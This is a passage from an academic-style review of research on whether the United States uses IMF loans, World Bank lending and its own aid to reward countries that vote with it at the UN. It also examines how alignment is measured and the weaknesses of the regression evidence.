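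Even a score based on all votes depends on which votes the dataset includes. The most widely used collection, maintained by Erik Voeten, grew out of older datasets with different rules for what to include. Fjelstul and colleagues found that in the May 2021 version, votes on amendments made up 17 per cent of the total before 1975 but were missing entirely from 27 later sessions. Two governments that usually agree on final texts but disagree on amendments could therefore appear to move closer after 1975 because of this gap in the data. The UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library (2024) publishes more consistent voting data, but these leave out defeated drafts and votes on single paragraphs. Fjelstul and colleagues have since built a fuller collection, the *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset*, which covers more than 22,000 decisions made with or without a vote from 1946 to 2023.

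Absences also make alignment hard to score. Heraty and Kilby describe research by Julia Morse and Bridget Coggins, who found that weaker states miss votes on purpose, particularly when the United States opposes Russia or China. An absence lets each side suppose that the country would have voted with it. Researchers who drop absences lose some of the votes on which a government was under the most pressure.

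Delegates also make mistakes. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly held 38 recorded votes in two and a quarter hours. The United States voted to keep two paragraphs of a resolution on the effects of nuclear war, then told the UN secretariat that it had meant to vote against both. Such corrections do not change the result, and older datasets sometimes record the original vote and sometimes the corrected one. A few errors matter little in a score based on dozens of votes, but they could shift a score based on ten.

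### Votes bought with aid

A more basic problem is that money can change votes. Heraty and Kilby cite several studies finding that the United States has bought Assembly votes with its own aid, and one finding that it has done so with World Bank and IMF money. If a country votes with the United States because it got a loan, a regression that treats the votes as the cause of the loan gets cause and effect backwards. Using votes from before the loan helps, but not if the country has received American aid for years, because its earlier votes will already reflect that aid.

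Bought votes can also make a country look like a usual friend of the great power when it is not. Suppose a government's own views would lead it to agree with the United States on 45 per cent of votes, and aid raises this to 70 per cent. A researcher testing the dirty-work hypothesis, under which hidden favours go mainly to countries that are not usual friends, would wrongly class this country as a friend, even though it is the kind of country the hypothesis is about. Ideal points do not solve this problem, because they are estimated from bought and sincere votes alike.

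The State Department's list of important votes offers a partial solution. Pressure should be strongest on those votes, so ordinary votes are a better guide to what a government thinks. According to Fjelstul and colleagues, Andersen and co-authors suggested that the gap in agreement with the United States between the two kinds of vote could measure vote-buying. If the government above agreed with the United States on 45 per cent of ordinary votes and 70 per cent of important ones, the gap would be 25 points. Heraty and Kilby report that countries, on average, side with the United States more often on important votes.

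A government can side with the United States more on important votes than on others without being paid, because the important votes may concern subjects on which it already agrees with Washington. A change within one country is more persuasive evidence of influence. Heraty and Kilby describe a study by Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen, who found that countries often moved towards the United States after a change of leader, mostly on important votes and much less on others. If the new leaders had just held different convictions, both kinds of vote should have changed. The pattern fits an attempt to win American favour, but it does not show that anybody was paid.

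### Treaties and memberships instead of votes

Copelovitch and Powers instead object that Assembly votes involve little commitment, because a government can vote with the United States without giving anything up. They compare the Assembly to the drinks after a summit rather than the negotiations. They prefer to look at the treaties and organizations a country has joined, because these commit it to policies for years.

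Their treaty measure comes from Yonatan Lupu, who estimated ideal points by treating the decision to join a treaty much like a vote. Trade was the best predictor of which treaties a country joined. In Lupu's full data, distances on this scale correlated at only 0.19 with distances based on Assembly votes, so the two describe different aspects of a relationship. Their membership measures come from Voeten and use organizations whose members span more than one continent. A narrower version counts only organizations with some power to settle disputes or enforce decisions, such as the World Trade Organization and the development banks.

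Baturo et al. (2017) show how to estimate governments' positions from their speeches in the UN's annual General Debate. Researchers can also estimate ideal points from the draft resolutions that governments sponsor together. Sponsorship takes more initiative than voting, and it leaves a record even when the Assembly adopts the text by consensus. Money can distort both measures, because governments can sell speeches and signatures as well as votes.

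### How the choice of measure changes the IMF results

In a draft for a 2021 conference, Copelovitch and Powers tested each measure on the same three outcomes: whether a country started an IMF programme, how large the loan was, and how many conditions came with it. Their data run from 1974 to 2014, although the treaty scores stop in 2009 and the records of conditions start in 1980. The regressions include country fixed effects and use each country's position in the previous year. They control for population, national income, type of government, Security Council membership, past IMF programmes and the Fund's own liquidity.

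The table shows what happened, on average, when a country was one standard deviation less aligned with the United States. If the Fund favours closely aligned countries, the values in the first two columns should be negative and those in the third positive.

| Measure of distance from the United States | Chance of a new programme (percentage points) | Loan size | Weighted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
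| Assembly votes | −3.5 | −1% | +9.8* |
| Treaties | +6* | +62%* | +10.4* |
| Organizations | +2 | −11% | −3.1 |
| Organizations with enforcement powers | −1 | −5% | +25.8* |

An asterisk marks an estimate that differs from zero at the 5 per cent level. The result for Assembly votes and new programmes is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to no change. New programmes began in roughly 13 per cent of country-years, so a fall of 3.5 percentage points would be substantial. A change of one standard deviation is large for a single country, however, because the standard deviation reflects differences between countries as well as changes over time.

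By contrast, on the treaty measure, countries further from the United States were about 6 points more likely to start a programme, with a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. Copelovitch and Powers take this as evidence against the idea that the United States steers the Fund's money to its friends. Another possible explanation is that the United States has stayed out of some treaties that nearly every other country has joined, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A country that joins one may move away from the United States on the treaty scale without becoming any less friendly.

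Their regressions also have some weaknesses. They include no year fixed effects, so a worldwide change that affected both treaty membership and demand for loans could produce a relationship between the two. They do not control for foreign reserves or debt, which are central to whether a country needs the IMF. The treaty results cover 144 countries up to 2009, while those for Assembly votes cover 159 up to 2014, so differences between the samples could explain some of the contrast. Copelovitch and Powers did repeat their analysis correcting for selection into IMF programmes, and say the main results held.

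They then replaced distance from the United States with distance from the average position of the IMF's five largest shareholders, which include the United States. When distance was measured by Assembly votes, a country one standard deviation further from the five was about 4.5 points less likely to start a programme, with a confidence interval of 1 to 8 points. This version also fits the data slightly better, with an Akaike information criterion (a measure of fit in which lower is better) of 2,818, against 2,829 for the United States alone. A gap of 11 would normally favour the five quite clearly, but the criterion assumes that country-years are independent, and the same countries appear year after year. When distance was measured by treaties, it had no detectable relationship with new programmes or loan size.

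The results for conditions are the paper's best evidence of favouritism. On three of the four measures, countries further from the United States had to accept more conditions. But for treaties and for organizations with enforcement powers, distance from the five shareholders gave almost the same result as distance from the United States. On Assembly votes, distance from the five was associated with 5.4 extra conditions, compared with 9.8 for distance from the United States, each with a standard error above 4. The difference is too small to tell whether the Fund was favouring countries close to the United States or countries close to the five shareholders.

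Copelovitch and Powers also tested what happens when the United States and the other four disagree. In most versions of the test, the gap between them made no difference. Only in the version that used memberships to measure alignment and loan size as the outcome did countries distant from the United States get smaller loans when the other four were closer to them than the United States was. This single result suggests that the United States could reduce loans its partners might have supported.

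Even a clean result would be hard to interpret, because rewards for loyal friends and loans to win over other governments would push the estimate in opposite directions and could cancel out.

### The case for keeping Assembly votes

Copelovitch and Powers show that Assembly votes correlate only very weakly with the size of IMF loans (−0.07) and the number of conditions (−0.03). This is limited evidence against using the votes to measure political alignment, because loans depend mostly on how much trouble a country is in, and even a good measure of alignment could have a low correlation with them. It would be more worrying if the votes didn't reflect foreign policy at all, but Bailey and colleagues report that their vote-based ideal points correlate strongly with measures of liberalism and pick up foreign-policy shifts better than older scores do.

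Defenders of using votes to measure alignment also argue that because resolutions are not binding, governments have less reason to hide their views, at least when nobody is paying for their votes. Joining a treaty or organization involves more commitment, but the decision may depend on trade, legal traditions or the capacity to comply.

Copelovitch and Powers see the stability of treaties and memberships as an advantage, because they do not shift with the Assembly's agenda. That stability is also a drawback in a regression with country fixed effects, which relies on changes within each country. A new government that wants to move closer to Washington can change its votes at the next session, but the treaties its predecessors joined usually stay in force.

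## Loans and aid: who gets money and how much

Once researchers have scored how close each country is to the United States, they can check whether closer countries get more money. They can count the money in several ways. Suppose the IMF approves a three-year programme of 300 million dollars, pays out 100 million in each of the first two years, and then stops because the government has broken its promises. A researcher could record this as one new programme, as 300 million committed, or as 200 million disbursed. Each measure can capture some favours and miss others.

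| Favour | New programme | Amount committed | Amount disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender approves a loan it would otherwise have refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lender makes the loan larger | No | Yes | Yes |
| The lender keeps paying after broken promises | No | No | Yes |

A study that only records whether a country started a programme would miss that Mexico's loan more than doubled in 1995. Thacker (1999), in *The High Politics of IMF Lending*, still chose that outcome, reasoning that politics has more room to affect the approval than the terms because the board approves or rejects a package the staff have already put together. The Mexican case suggests otherwise, but he got similar political results when he used the loan's size relative to the economy.

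Favours also appear sooner in aid commitments than in payments. Kuziemko and Werker measured American aid by what officials authorized and UN aid by what agencies paid out. American aid to countries elected to the Security Council jumped in the year of the election, before their terms began. UN aid to these countries rose more slowly and took a year longer to fall back. A researcher who compared payments with membership year by year would therefore date some of the aid too late.

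The controls for need that a study requires depend on where its variation in political interest comes from. Thacker compares countries that vote differently and may also differ in many other ways, so he needs a long list of controls: the balance of payments, debt, interest payments, reserves, income per head and any earlier IMF programme that was cancelled. Studies of the Security Council rely on the timing of a country's turn on the Council and can use a shorter list, often just income and population alongside country and year fixed effects. Adding controls can also shrink the sample, because poor countries often lack the data. When Kuziemko and Werker added income per head, they lost a quarter of their observations, and their estimated increase in aid for the Council's busiest years fell from 170 to 110 per cent. Either the control or the change of sample could explain the fall.

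### Moving towards the United States

Thacker studied whether 87 developing countries received a standard IMF loan in each year from 1985 to 1994. He scored their alignment with the United States from 0 to 1, using the ten to fifteen General Assembly votes a year that the State Department considered most important. He then separated a country's alignment two years before the loan from the change in its alignment over the following year.

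Movement had a clear effect. The odds of getting a loan were about a third higher for a country that switched one vote in ten towards the United States. The effect of position was smaller and not statistically significant. The table shows the estimated chance of a loan for a country that is average in every other respect.

| Position two years before | Moves to 0 | Moves to 0.5 | Moves to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
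| 0 (never agrees) | 6.5% | 21.3% | 51.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 29.8% |
| 1 (always agrees) | 1.1% | 4.2% | 14.7% |

A former opponent that moves to the middle has a better chance than a loyal friend whose position doesn't change. Most actual moves were much smaller. For a country at 0.5, a typical move of about 0.16 would have raised its chance from 10 to 14 per cent.

This pattern suggests bargaining, because the United States has a reason to pay a government that could shift its votes, while one that always votes with Washington has nothing more to offer. Bargaining would also explain some loans that had puzzled earlier researchers. Hungary, Yugoslavia and Romania were all communist, yet they were among the Fund's fifteen largest borrowers between 1952 and 1984. All three had distanced themselves from Moscow. Czechoslovakia and Poland, which stayed closer to the Soviet line, got no loans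 in those years.

The evidence that position did not matter is weaker than it looks. Let P be a country's position two years before the loan and L its position one year before. Thacker's main estimate of the political effect on the log-odds of a loan is

1.00 × P + 2.86 × (L − P) = 2.86 × L − 1.85 × P

If the Fund had simply favoured countries that were close to the United States last year, P would drop out of the right-hand side, and the two coefficients on the left would be equal. A difference between them would therefore point to bargaining. They differ by 1.85, or about 1.6 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which is suggestive but not firm evidence. Random noise in the scores is unlikely to explain the difference, because two noisy measures of the same stable closeness should both have positive coefficients.

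Most of the evidence for bargaining comes from the last years of the Cold War. For 1985 to 1989, the coefficients are 0.60 on position and 3.61 on movement. For 1990 to 1994, they are 3.12 and 4.33, both significant, and their difference is well within the margin of error. Thacker concludes that after the Cold War the United States began to reward loyal friends as well as new ones. The later figures are equally consistent with the Fund favouring whichever countries were closest to Washington the year before.

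A new government might also change both its votes and its economic policies, and the IMF might be rewarding the policies. Thacker added measures of democracy, openness to trade, budget deficits and money growth. None of them had a detectable effect, and movement still mattered. American exports to a country and American investment there had no detectable effect either, which counts against the theory that the Fund was serving American business. But his regressions have no country or year fixed effects. If the Assembly's agenda made most countries look friendlier in a year when the Fund lent more, the regressions would attribute the extra lending to their movement.

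### What a Security Council seat brings

Kuziemko and Werker estimated the value of a Security Council seat from 5,425 observations of developing countries between 1946 and 2001. A country's total American aid, economic and military, was 59 per cent higher when it was on the Council than when it was not. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 155 per cent, so this average alone would not be very convincing.

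The differences between years are more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker divided years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members got no extra aid in the years with the fewest articles and about 170 per cent more in the years with the most, though the interval is very wide, at 14 to 540 per cent. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council. It was about 50 per cent higher in the election year and the first year of the term, and roughly double in the second year. After the country left the Council, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

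Countries that got no aid also affect these percentages. Kuziemko and Werker replaced each zero with one dollar, so a rise from zero to $13,000, about the smallest nonzero amount in the data, counts as larger than a rise from $13,000 to $100 million. The main result also held when they dropped the zeros.

They found a smaller effect on aid from the UN itself. Over all years the increase was 8 per cent and could easily have been chance, but in the busiest years it was 53 per cent. It seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, which they say the United States has long controlled. The American government could apparently reward a Council member through an international organization as well as from its own budget.

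Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for the same effect at the IMF and the World Bank. They found that elected Council members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes and received more World Bank projects. The IMF result is not secure, since Copelovitch and Powers found only a weak relationship between Council membership and new programmes. One possible reason is that members are rewarded only if they vote as a great power wants.

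### Paying for votes

The United States has punished Security Council members as well as rewarded them. When Yemen voted against authorizing force against Iraq in 1990, Secretary of State James Baker called it the most expensive vote Yemen had ever cast, and the United States cut off its $70 million in aid. Average aid across all members combines such punishments with the rewards.

In *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (2022), the published version of their 2018 paper, Dreher, Lang and colleagues therefore separated members that never voted against the United States in a given year from those that did at least once. Abstentions did not count as votes against. The table shows how much more each group received than countries outside the Council, and an asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

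| | American aid | IMF loans | World Bank loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All elected members | +18% | +7% | +30%* |
| Never voted against the United States | +42%* | +51%* | +51%* |
| Voted against it at least once | +1% | −20% | +16% |

Membership alone had almost no effect on IMF lending, and a pattern appears only when members are separated by how they voted. The difference between loyal and disloyal members is statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans but not for World Bank loans (p = 0.13), so the World Bank may have lent more to members regardless of how they voted.

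The IMF and World Bank estimates are good evidence that loyal members did better. But because the figures include countries with no loan, they don't show whether more loyal members borrowed or whether each borrowed more. For the IMF, if seven more loyal members in every hundred had an average-sized loan, the result would be the same 51 per cent increase, even if no existing loan grew.

Dreher and colleagues controlled for each country's General Assembly votes in the previous year to check that the money did not simply follow general friendliness, and the estimates barely changed. They also found that votes on prominent resolutions accounted for the relationship. Both results make it more likely that the Council votes themselves mattered, but they don't rule out the possibility that a government with a new political direction was changing its votes and its economic policies at the same time.

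### The dirty-work hypothesis

According to the dirty-work hypothesis, which goes back to the economist Roland Vaubel, the United States pays for votes through the IMF and the World Bank to avoid being seen doing it. This would explain why it uses institutions whose control it shares with other governments when it could use its own aid.

According to Dreher and colleagues, direct aid to a government that usually opposes the United States gives the president's opponents something to attack. A World Bank loan is harder to blame on the president, because few voters know how the Bank decides, and the White House can say the staff or the other members were responsible. The borrower may also prefer a World Bank loan, because a government known for defying Washington would look suspicious if it suddenly took American money and voted with the United States.

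If the hypothesis is right, loyal votes from friends should bring more American aid, and loyal votes from other countries should bring more IMF and World Bank money. In the first of two tests, Dreher and colleagues counted a country as a friend if it had received any American aid between two and five years earlier. Among countries that had not, a year of loyal voting was associated with IMF lending more than 200 per cent higher and World Bank lending more than 150 per cent higher. Among friends, it was associated with more American aid but no significant increase in lending from either institution. The estimates for IMF and World Bank lending to non-friends are rough, because only about a fifth of the observations are of countries without recent American aid, and few of those countries were on the Council at any one time.

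The second test used General Assembly votes from the same earlier years and showed the same pattern. Among the countries least aligned with the United States, loyal Council votes were associated with about twice as much IMF lending. Assembly votes also seem to reflect how the American public views the countries casting them. In 188 cases with Gallup polls, Americans tended to have a more favourable view of countries that voted more often with the United States (a correlation of 0.70).

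Ecuador and Jordan illustrate the two routes. Ecuador's president, Rodrigo Borja, had reversed many of the country's pro-American policies before it joined the Council in 1991. During its term, Ecuador supported twelve American-backed resolutions on Iraq and abstained on two. American aid fell, while World Bank commitments rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, then fell to $173 million in 1991. Jordan, an American ally, had borrowed from both lenders for years. When it joined the Council in 2014, its American aid more than doubled, while its borrowing from them stayed flat. Dreher and colleagues chose these cases to show the logic, so the cases add little to the statistical evidence.

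A politically distant country that supports the United States on every Council vote has in effect moved towards it, so the result for the IMF resembles Thacker's. But a simple reward for moving would not explain why American aid stayed the same. The dirty-work hypothesis adds that the United States chooses to reward such countries through the IMF rather than through its own aid.

Secrecy is harder to demonstrate. The 2018 version of the paper by Dreher and colleagues opens with the example of Russia. American aid to Russia fell from 2.5 billion dollars in 1994 to about half a billion a year from 1996 to 1998, while the IMF approved 6 billion dollars in 1995, more than 10 billion in 1996 and 18 billion in 1998. But President Clinton did not hide his support for lending to Russia, which he publicly described as strong. He had another reason to prefer the IMF, since his opponents had taken control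 of Congress in January 1995.

### When Congress is in the way

*Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby, 2026) combines a president's wish to hide favours with the difficulty of getting aid approved under divided government. Opponents who control a chamber can also hold hearings about an embarrassing payment. *International Consequences of Domestic Politics* (2024) replicated four earlier studies of the World Bank and found that the Bank is more useful to a president when government is divided.

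The theory predicts extra money in only two situations. When one party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, friendly countries that vote with the United States on the Council should get more American aid. When government is divided, countries that are not friendly should get more from the World Bank. Otherwise the president either can't get the aid approved, doesn't want to be seen giving it, or has no need to use up goodwill at the Bank.

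The data cover developing countries from 1961 to 2015. The larger sample, used for American aid, has 5,287 country-years off the Council and 344 on it. In 161 of those 344, the member never voted against the United States. In the other 183 it did so at least once, but members in this group still agreed with the United States on 88 per cent of votes on average. The group includes Peru in 2006, which agreed on 99 per cent.

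Foncillas and colleagues estimated the effect of fully loyal voting for all years, and separately for years of unified and divided government. The regressions include country and year fixed effects, income, population and earlier alignment in the General Assembly. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Extra money for members that never voted against the United States | All years | Unified government | Divided government |
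|---|---|---|---|
| American aid | +33%* | +62%* | +3% |
| World Bank loans | +49%* | +6% | +67%* |

The effect on aid is close to zero under divided government, as is the effect on World Bank lending under unified government. A difference in statistical significance does not prove that two effects differ, but the gaps here are large. The pattern also held when the researchers matched each observation with others from the same year and with a similar history of alignment. In that smaller sample, the effect was 53 per cent for aid under unified government and 70 per cent for World Bank lending under divided government.

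Splitting countries by alignment supported the other half of the prediction. Under unified government, American aid rose only for members that scored above about 0.5 on earlier agreement with the United States (40 per cent of the sample). Under divided government, World Bank lending rose only for members that scored below 0.47 (70 per cent). There was no significant effect on aid under divided government or on World Bank lending under unified government.

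### Why the Bank's extra money goes to countries that are not friends

One reason is the wish to avoid embarrassment. Foncillas and colleagues add another, based on how much countries already borrow. When Congress blocks aid, the United States may press the Bank to lend more to its friends, whether or not they are on the Council. Rewarding these friends further for a Council vote would raise their loans so far above the Bank's norms that its managers and other shareholders would object. Countries that are not friends borrow less to begin with, so their loans can increase a lot without looking unusual.

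Suppose the Bank would normally lend 100 million dollars to a country of a certain size and income, but lends 130 million to a friend and 70 million to a country that is not a friend. A 67 per cent increase would raise the friend's loan to 217 million, which anyone would notice, and the other country's to 117 million. An observer who compared the second loan with the normal 100 million would think it only mildly generous and miss that it had risen by two-thirds. The favour shows up clearly only when researchers compare the same country's loans across years, as they do when they use fixed effects.

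This explanation is plausible, but the regressions do not test it directly. A direct test would look for evidence that the Bank's managers or other shareholders had resisted larger loans to America's friends. Earlier studies had already found both halves of the pattern in much the same data, so the 2026 study's contribution is to show that the two occur together.

Foncillas and colleagues also tested whether more friendly countries vote against the United States under divided government, as they should if the president cannot then pay them. Between 1946 and 2024, Council members cast about thirteen more votes a year against the American position when government was divided, or ten more if the permanent members are excluded. The difference remained after they controlled for the number of votes, the Cold War and the president's party. This fits the theory, but the Council's agenda also changes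 from year to year, and an unpopular American policy could both turn Council members against the United States and lose the president's party seats in Congress.

### What the divided-government result leaves out

The study excludes the IMF. In its sample, countries received American aid in 78 per cent of observations but had IMF programmes in only 31 per cent. The average IMF programme was three times as large as the average amount of aid, paid for different things and could come with strict conditions. Borrowing from the Fund might also alarm investors, which would make a programme a poor reward for a country that did not need the money. Any test would have to focus on countries at risk of sudden capital flight, and only two such countries in the data sat on the Council under unified government: Panama in 1977 and Slovakia in 2006.

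These are good reasons, but they leave the theory untested at the organization where the dirty-work effect looked strongest. In a 2025 draft, Foncillas and colleagues note that two earlier studies found no robust difference in American influence at the IMF between divided and unified government. In 1995, a president blocked by Congress did turn to the Fund to help Mexico, but Mexico was a friendly country in a financial crisis, and the United States was not buying a Council vote.

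The other main limitation is that Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers in only one stretch of the data, from 2003 to 2006. Those years contain nine cases of a member that never voted against the United States. The results for unified government therefore mostly describe Democratic presidents and can't show whether a Republican president with a Republican Congress would behave the same way. The data stop in 2015, before Republicans again controlled both branches in 2017–18 and 2025–26.

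The years of unified government are also clustered. By the study's definition, eight of the 20 unified years between 1961 and 2015 fell between 1961 and 1968. The World Bank data start only in 1968, which leaves 13 unified years out of 48, so the estimate of 6 per cent for the Bank is based on limited evidence. The clustering also means that comparing unified with divided government is partly comparing the 1960s with later decades. Dreher and colleagues noticed that their aid results were stronger in the 1960s, and their World Bank results stronger in the 1980s, when government was divided in every year but the first. Something else about those decades could have produced part of the pattern, though Foncillas and colleagues find the same World Bank pattern after the Cold War, which makes that explanation less likely.

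### Lenders with a different dominant member

If dominant members generally use lenders this way, Japan should do so at the Asian Development Bank, where it and the United States are the leading shareholders. Studies do not all agree that it does. Oriola and Saadaoui (2026), in *Geopolitical Alignment and the Catalytic Effects of International Financial Institution Lending*, summarize earlier research as showing that countries closely aligned with Japan had preferential access to the bank's loans. But Foncillas and colleagues, in their draft, describe one of the studies cited there, by Kaya and co-authors in 2021, as an exception to the usual finding that regional banks favour their main shareholders' interests.

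Researchers also disagree about what to expect from Japan. In JOP Blog's *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies*, Dreher and co-authors suggest that Japan and Germany have good reason to work through organizations, because the memory of the Second World War makes open pressure awkward. Foncillas and colleagues agree that Japan prefers a quiet approach, but they expect it to use informal influence less often than the United States does, partly because domestic politics differ in a parliamentary system.

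They expect the same of China, which leads the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and holds nearly 30 per cent of its shares. China has no opposition party to block its aid, and its public learns little about where the money goes, so the government has less to hide at home, but borrowers may still have something to hide. The draft's example is India, where loans from China arouse considerable suspicion, while loans from the Chinese-led bank have attracted much less attention.

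## Conditions, forecasts and ratings: favours in the terms and in the judgements

Two governments can borrow the same amount from the IMF on very different terms. One may have to cut spending, raise taxes and sell a state bank, while the other only has to keep its deficit below a ceiling. A comparison of loan sizes would show no favouritism, even though the second government avoids most of the political trouble a programme brings. Easy terms also attract less attention than a large loan, because few people read the conditions.

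Most member states have little say over these terms. According to Stone, the borrower's own representative is the only director who takes part in the negotiations, and directors do not see the briefs that limit what IMF staff can concede. The board cannot amend the resulting programme. But the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travelled, which gave Washington information about the terms that other shareholders lacked.

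### Counting conditions

Researchers can count a programme's conditions, count the policy areas they cover (the programme's scope), or add up the conditions with more weight on the strict ones. In the invented example below, binding conditions, which stop the money if the borrower fails to meet them, have a weight of 1 and others have a weight of ½.

| | Binding conditions | Other conditions | Number | Policy areas | Weighted total |
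|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 4 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Programme B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Programme A looks stricter by number of conditions, and Programme B on the other two measures. The weights are also a matter of judgement. If other conditions had a weight of ¾, Programme A's total would be 10, and it would again look stricter.

None of these measures shows how hard a condition is to meet. Publishing a report and closing a bank each count as one condition. Winter et al. (2025), in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, note that prominent studies use the number of conditions as a proxy for how onerous a loan is, although conditions differ a great deal. Scope, the number of sectors a loan covers, has the same weakness. A World Bank official told Clark and Dolan (2020, *Pleasing the Principal*) that a loan covering several sectors is not necessarily more demanding than a loan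 covering one.

Governments seem, on average, to bargain for fewer conditions, so it is reasonable to treat a short list as a favour. Some governments may welcome conditions, because a government that wants reforms can accept tough terms and blame the lender for them. If this were common, governments with more coalition partners to overcome should accept broader programmes. But Stone found that each additional party in a coalition was associated with IMF programmes covering about 2 per cent fewer policy areas. Democracies also had narrower programmes than other borrowers.

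### American aid and the scope of IMF programmes

Stone's records cover 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted their conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on government borrowing, exchange-rate rules and privatization. In an average month, a borrower's next review would test conditions in six of these categories. The count leaves out prior actions, the changes a government has to make before the board approves its loan. A friendly country that did more in advance and promised less for later would therefore appear to have received easier terms.

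Stone's selection model estimates how likely a government was to apply for a programme and how likely the IMF was to approve it. To help explain a programme's scope, he uses these two probabilities as measures of how much each side wanted a deal. Countries that the Fund was more likely to approve had conditions in fewer areas. Since recipients of American aid were among those countries, he concludes that American support weakens the Fund's bargaining position. Staff cannot easily threaten to refuse a borrower that their largest shareholder wants to help.

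He also tests directly whether aid from the United States goes with narrower programmes, using the aid to indicate how much Washington cares about a country. It does, but only for some borrowers. Leaving out a term for weak administration, one more unit of aid changes the logarithm of the number of policy areas by

0.0020 − 0.000014T − 0.000027D − 0.000043S

where T is trade as a percentage of national income, D is debt payments as a percentage of exports, and S is the percentage of foreign debt that falls due within a year. For a borrower of average vulnerability, T is about 67, D about 18 and S about 10. The three negative terms then add up to −0.0019 and almost exactly cancel the first, so aid makes no difference. Above those levels, aid goes with fewer conditions. In a highly vulnerable country with a capable administration, a typical increase in aid (one standard deviation) reduced a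 programme's scope by a third, which would take an average programme from six areas to four.

This fits Stone's theory that governments save their influence in Washington for emergencies. For countries that received no American aid, vulnerability had no effect on scope. An alternative explanation would need another factor that matters only when a country is both vulnerable and important to the United States. That is hard to satisfy, but an emergency in a large, well-connected economy might call for a quick and narrow programme on its merits.

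In the least vulnerable countries with weak administrations, more aid was associated with programmes about 20 per cent broader. Stone suggests that the Fund's managers take the chance to impose more conditions when the US government is not watching, though few programmes fall into this group.

The choice of measure matters here too, since voting with the United States in the General Assembly had no detectable effect on scope. Results from the two-decision model are also fragile. Clark and Dolan quote a later warning by Stone that results from such models "are not generally robust to specification changes".

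### Favours that nobody asked for

Clark and Dolan looked for the same favouritism in the World Bank's budget loans, which go to a government's general funds instead of a particular project and make up about a quarter of the Bank's lending. Their data cover every prior action the Bank required from 2005 to October 2018. Because a borrower almost always has to complete these actions before the board approves the loan, a short list of them reflects what the Bank asked for, not how leniently it enforced the terms later.

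They compared each country with itself over time, measuring its distance from the United States by its General Assembly votes the year before. When a country was one standard deviation further away, it faced about 5 per cent more conditions, covering about 10 per cent more policy areas. The Bank's informal norm was seven or eight conditions per loan after 2012, so 5 per cent is less than half a condition. Moving from the closest position in the data to the most distant was associated with 30 per cent more conditions and 60 per cent more policy areas.

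The result for policy areas is more robust than the result for the number of conditions. The latter was no longer statistically significant when Clark and Dolan dropped loans with missing data, which removed over 40 per cent of the sample, or when they added year fixed effects. The effect on policy areas remained significant in both tests.

Conditions for countries closer to the United States also more often contained words such as "published" and "management", while those for more distant countries more often contained "law" and "budget". This suggests that the closer countries had to produce plans and reports while the others had to change legislation, but word counts are a rough guide to how painful a reform is.

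Clark and Dolan doubt that the United States asked for any of this. If borrowers were trading votes for easier terms, members of the Security Council should have got the best deals, because they had the most to offer. Clark and Dolan cite earlier research showing that Council members faced 30 per cent fewer conditions at the IMF. At the Bank, a Council seat made no detectable difference. This was true even for the 60 per cent of loans that went to countries without an IMF programme, where governments could not have been using their influence to soften the IMF's harsher terms instead. The officials interviewed for the study could not recall asking for weaker conditions or being asked for them.

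They propose that Bank staff favour America's friends on their own initiative, without the US government contacting anybody. Staff may want to please that government because it contributes most to the Bank's fund for poor countries, which donors refill every three years. For example, they might hurry a loan to a valued ally and drop some conditions to save time. Alternatively, staff may share the US government's view of which governments are responsible.

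This explanation is plausible, but Clark and Dolan developed it after seeing their results, and much of the support for it comes from finding no evidence of bargaining. Only about a tenth of their observations involve Council members, so they could have missed a modest effect of a seat. Council members also receive more World Bank projects, as Dreher and colleagues found, so the United States may reward votes with money and leave the conditions unchanged. The officials' surprise at the finding is consistent with unconscious bias, but also with other causes, such as friendly governments having policies that the Bank already liked. Clark and Dolan tried to control for this with a score for each government's economic ideology, and the link with voting remained. But they had only one score per country, from before the period they studied, and had to remove the country fixed effects to use it.

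### Comparing forecasts with what happened

For conditions, as for loans, researchers have to estimate what a country would have received without favouritism. Forecasts can be compared with what later happened. The IMF publishes growth and inflation forecasts for nearly every country. Its staff start with an economic model and then adjust by judgement. Governments like favourable forecasts, especially before elections, and a pessimistic one can frighten investors.

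Let F be the forecast, R the actual result and e = F − R the error. If staff use everything they know and report their honest expectation, then

E(e | X) = 0

for any fact X that they knew at the time. In words, the errors should average zero for every group of countries that can be identified in advance, including America's friends. A country in crisis may well have high inflation, but an honest forecaster will already have allowed for that. The researcher does not need to measure the country's need, which is the hardest part of a study of loans.

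Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, applied this idea to the IMF's autumn forecasts for the following year, covering as many as 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. The forecasts had no general bias towards good news. Inflation forecasts for rich countries were optimistic, too low by 0.24 percentage points on average, but growth forecasts for other countries were pessimistic, too low by 0.36 points.

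A political pattern appeared before elections. Let V be the share of General Assembly votes on which a country agreed with the United States, with abstentions counting as half. In their fullest standard regression, an approaching election changed the error in the inflation forecast by

6.49 − 12.36V

percentage points. For the country that agreed least with the United States (V = 0.10), the forecast became about 5 points too pessimistic compared with other years. For the country that agreed most (V = 0.95), it became about 5 points too optimistic. The change of slope is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the estimate for the friendliest country narrowly misses even the 10 per cent level. Away from elections, alignment had no clear effect in this regression, and neither did a seat on the Security Council.

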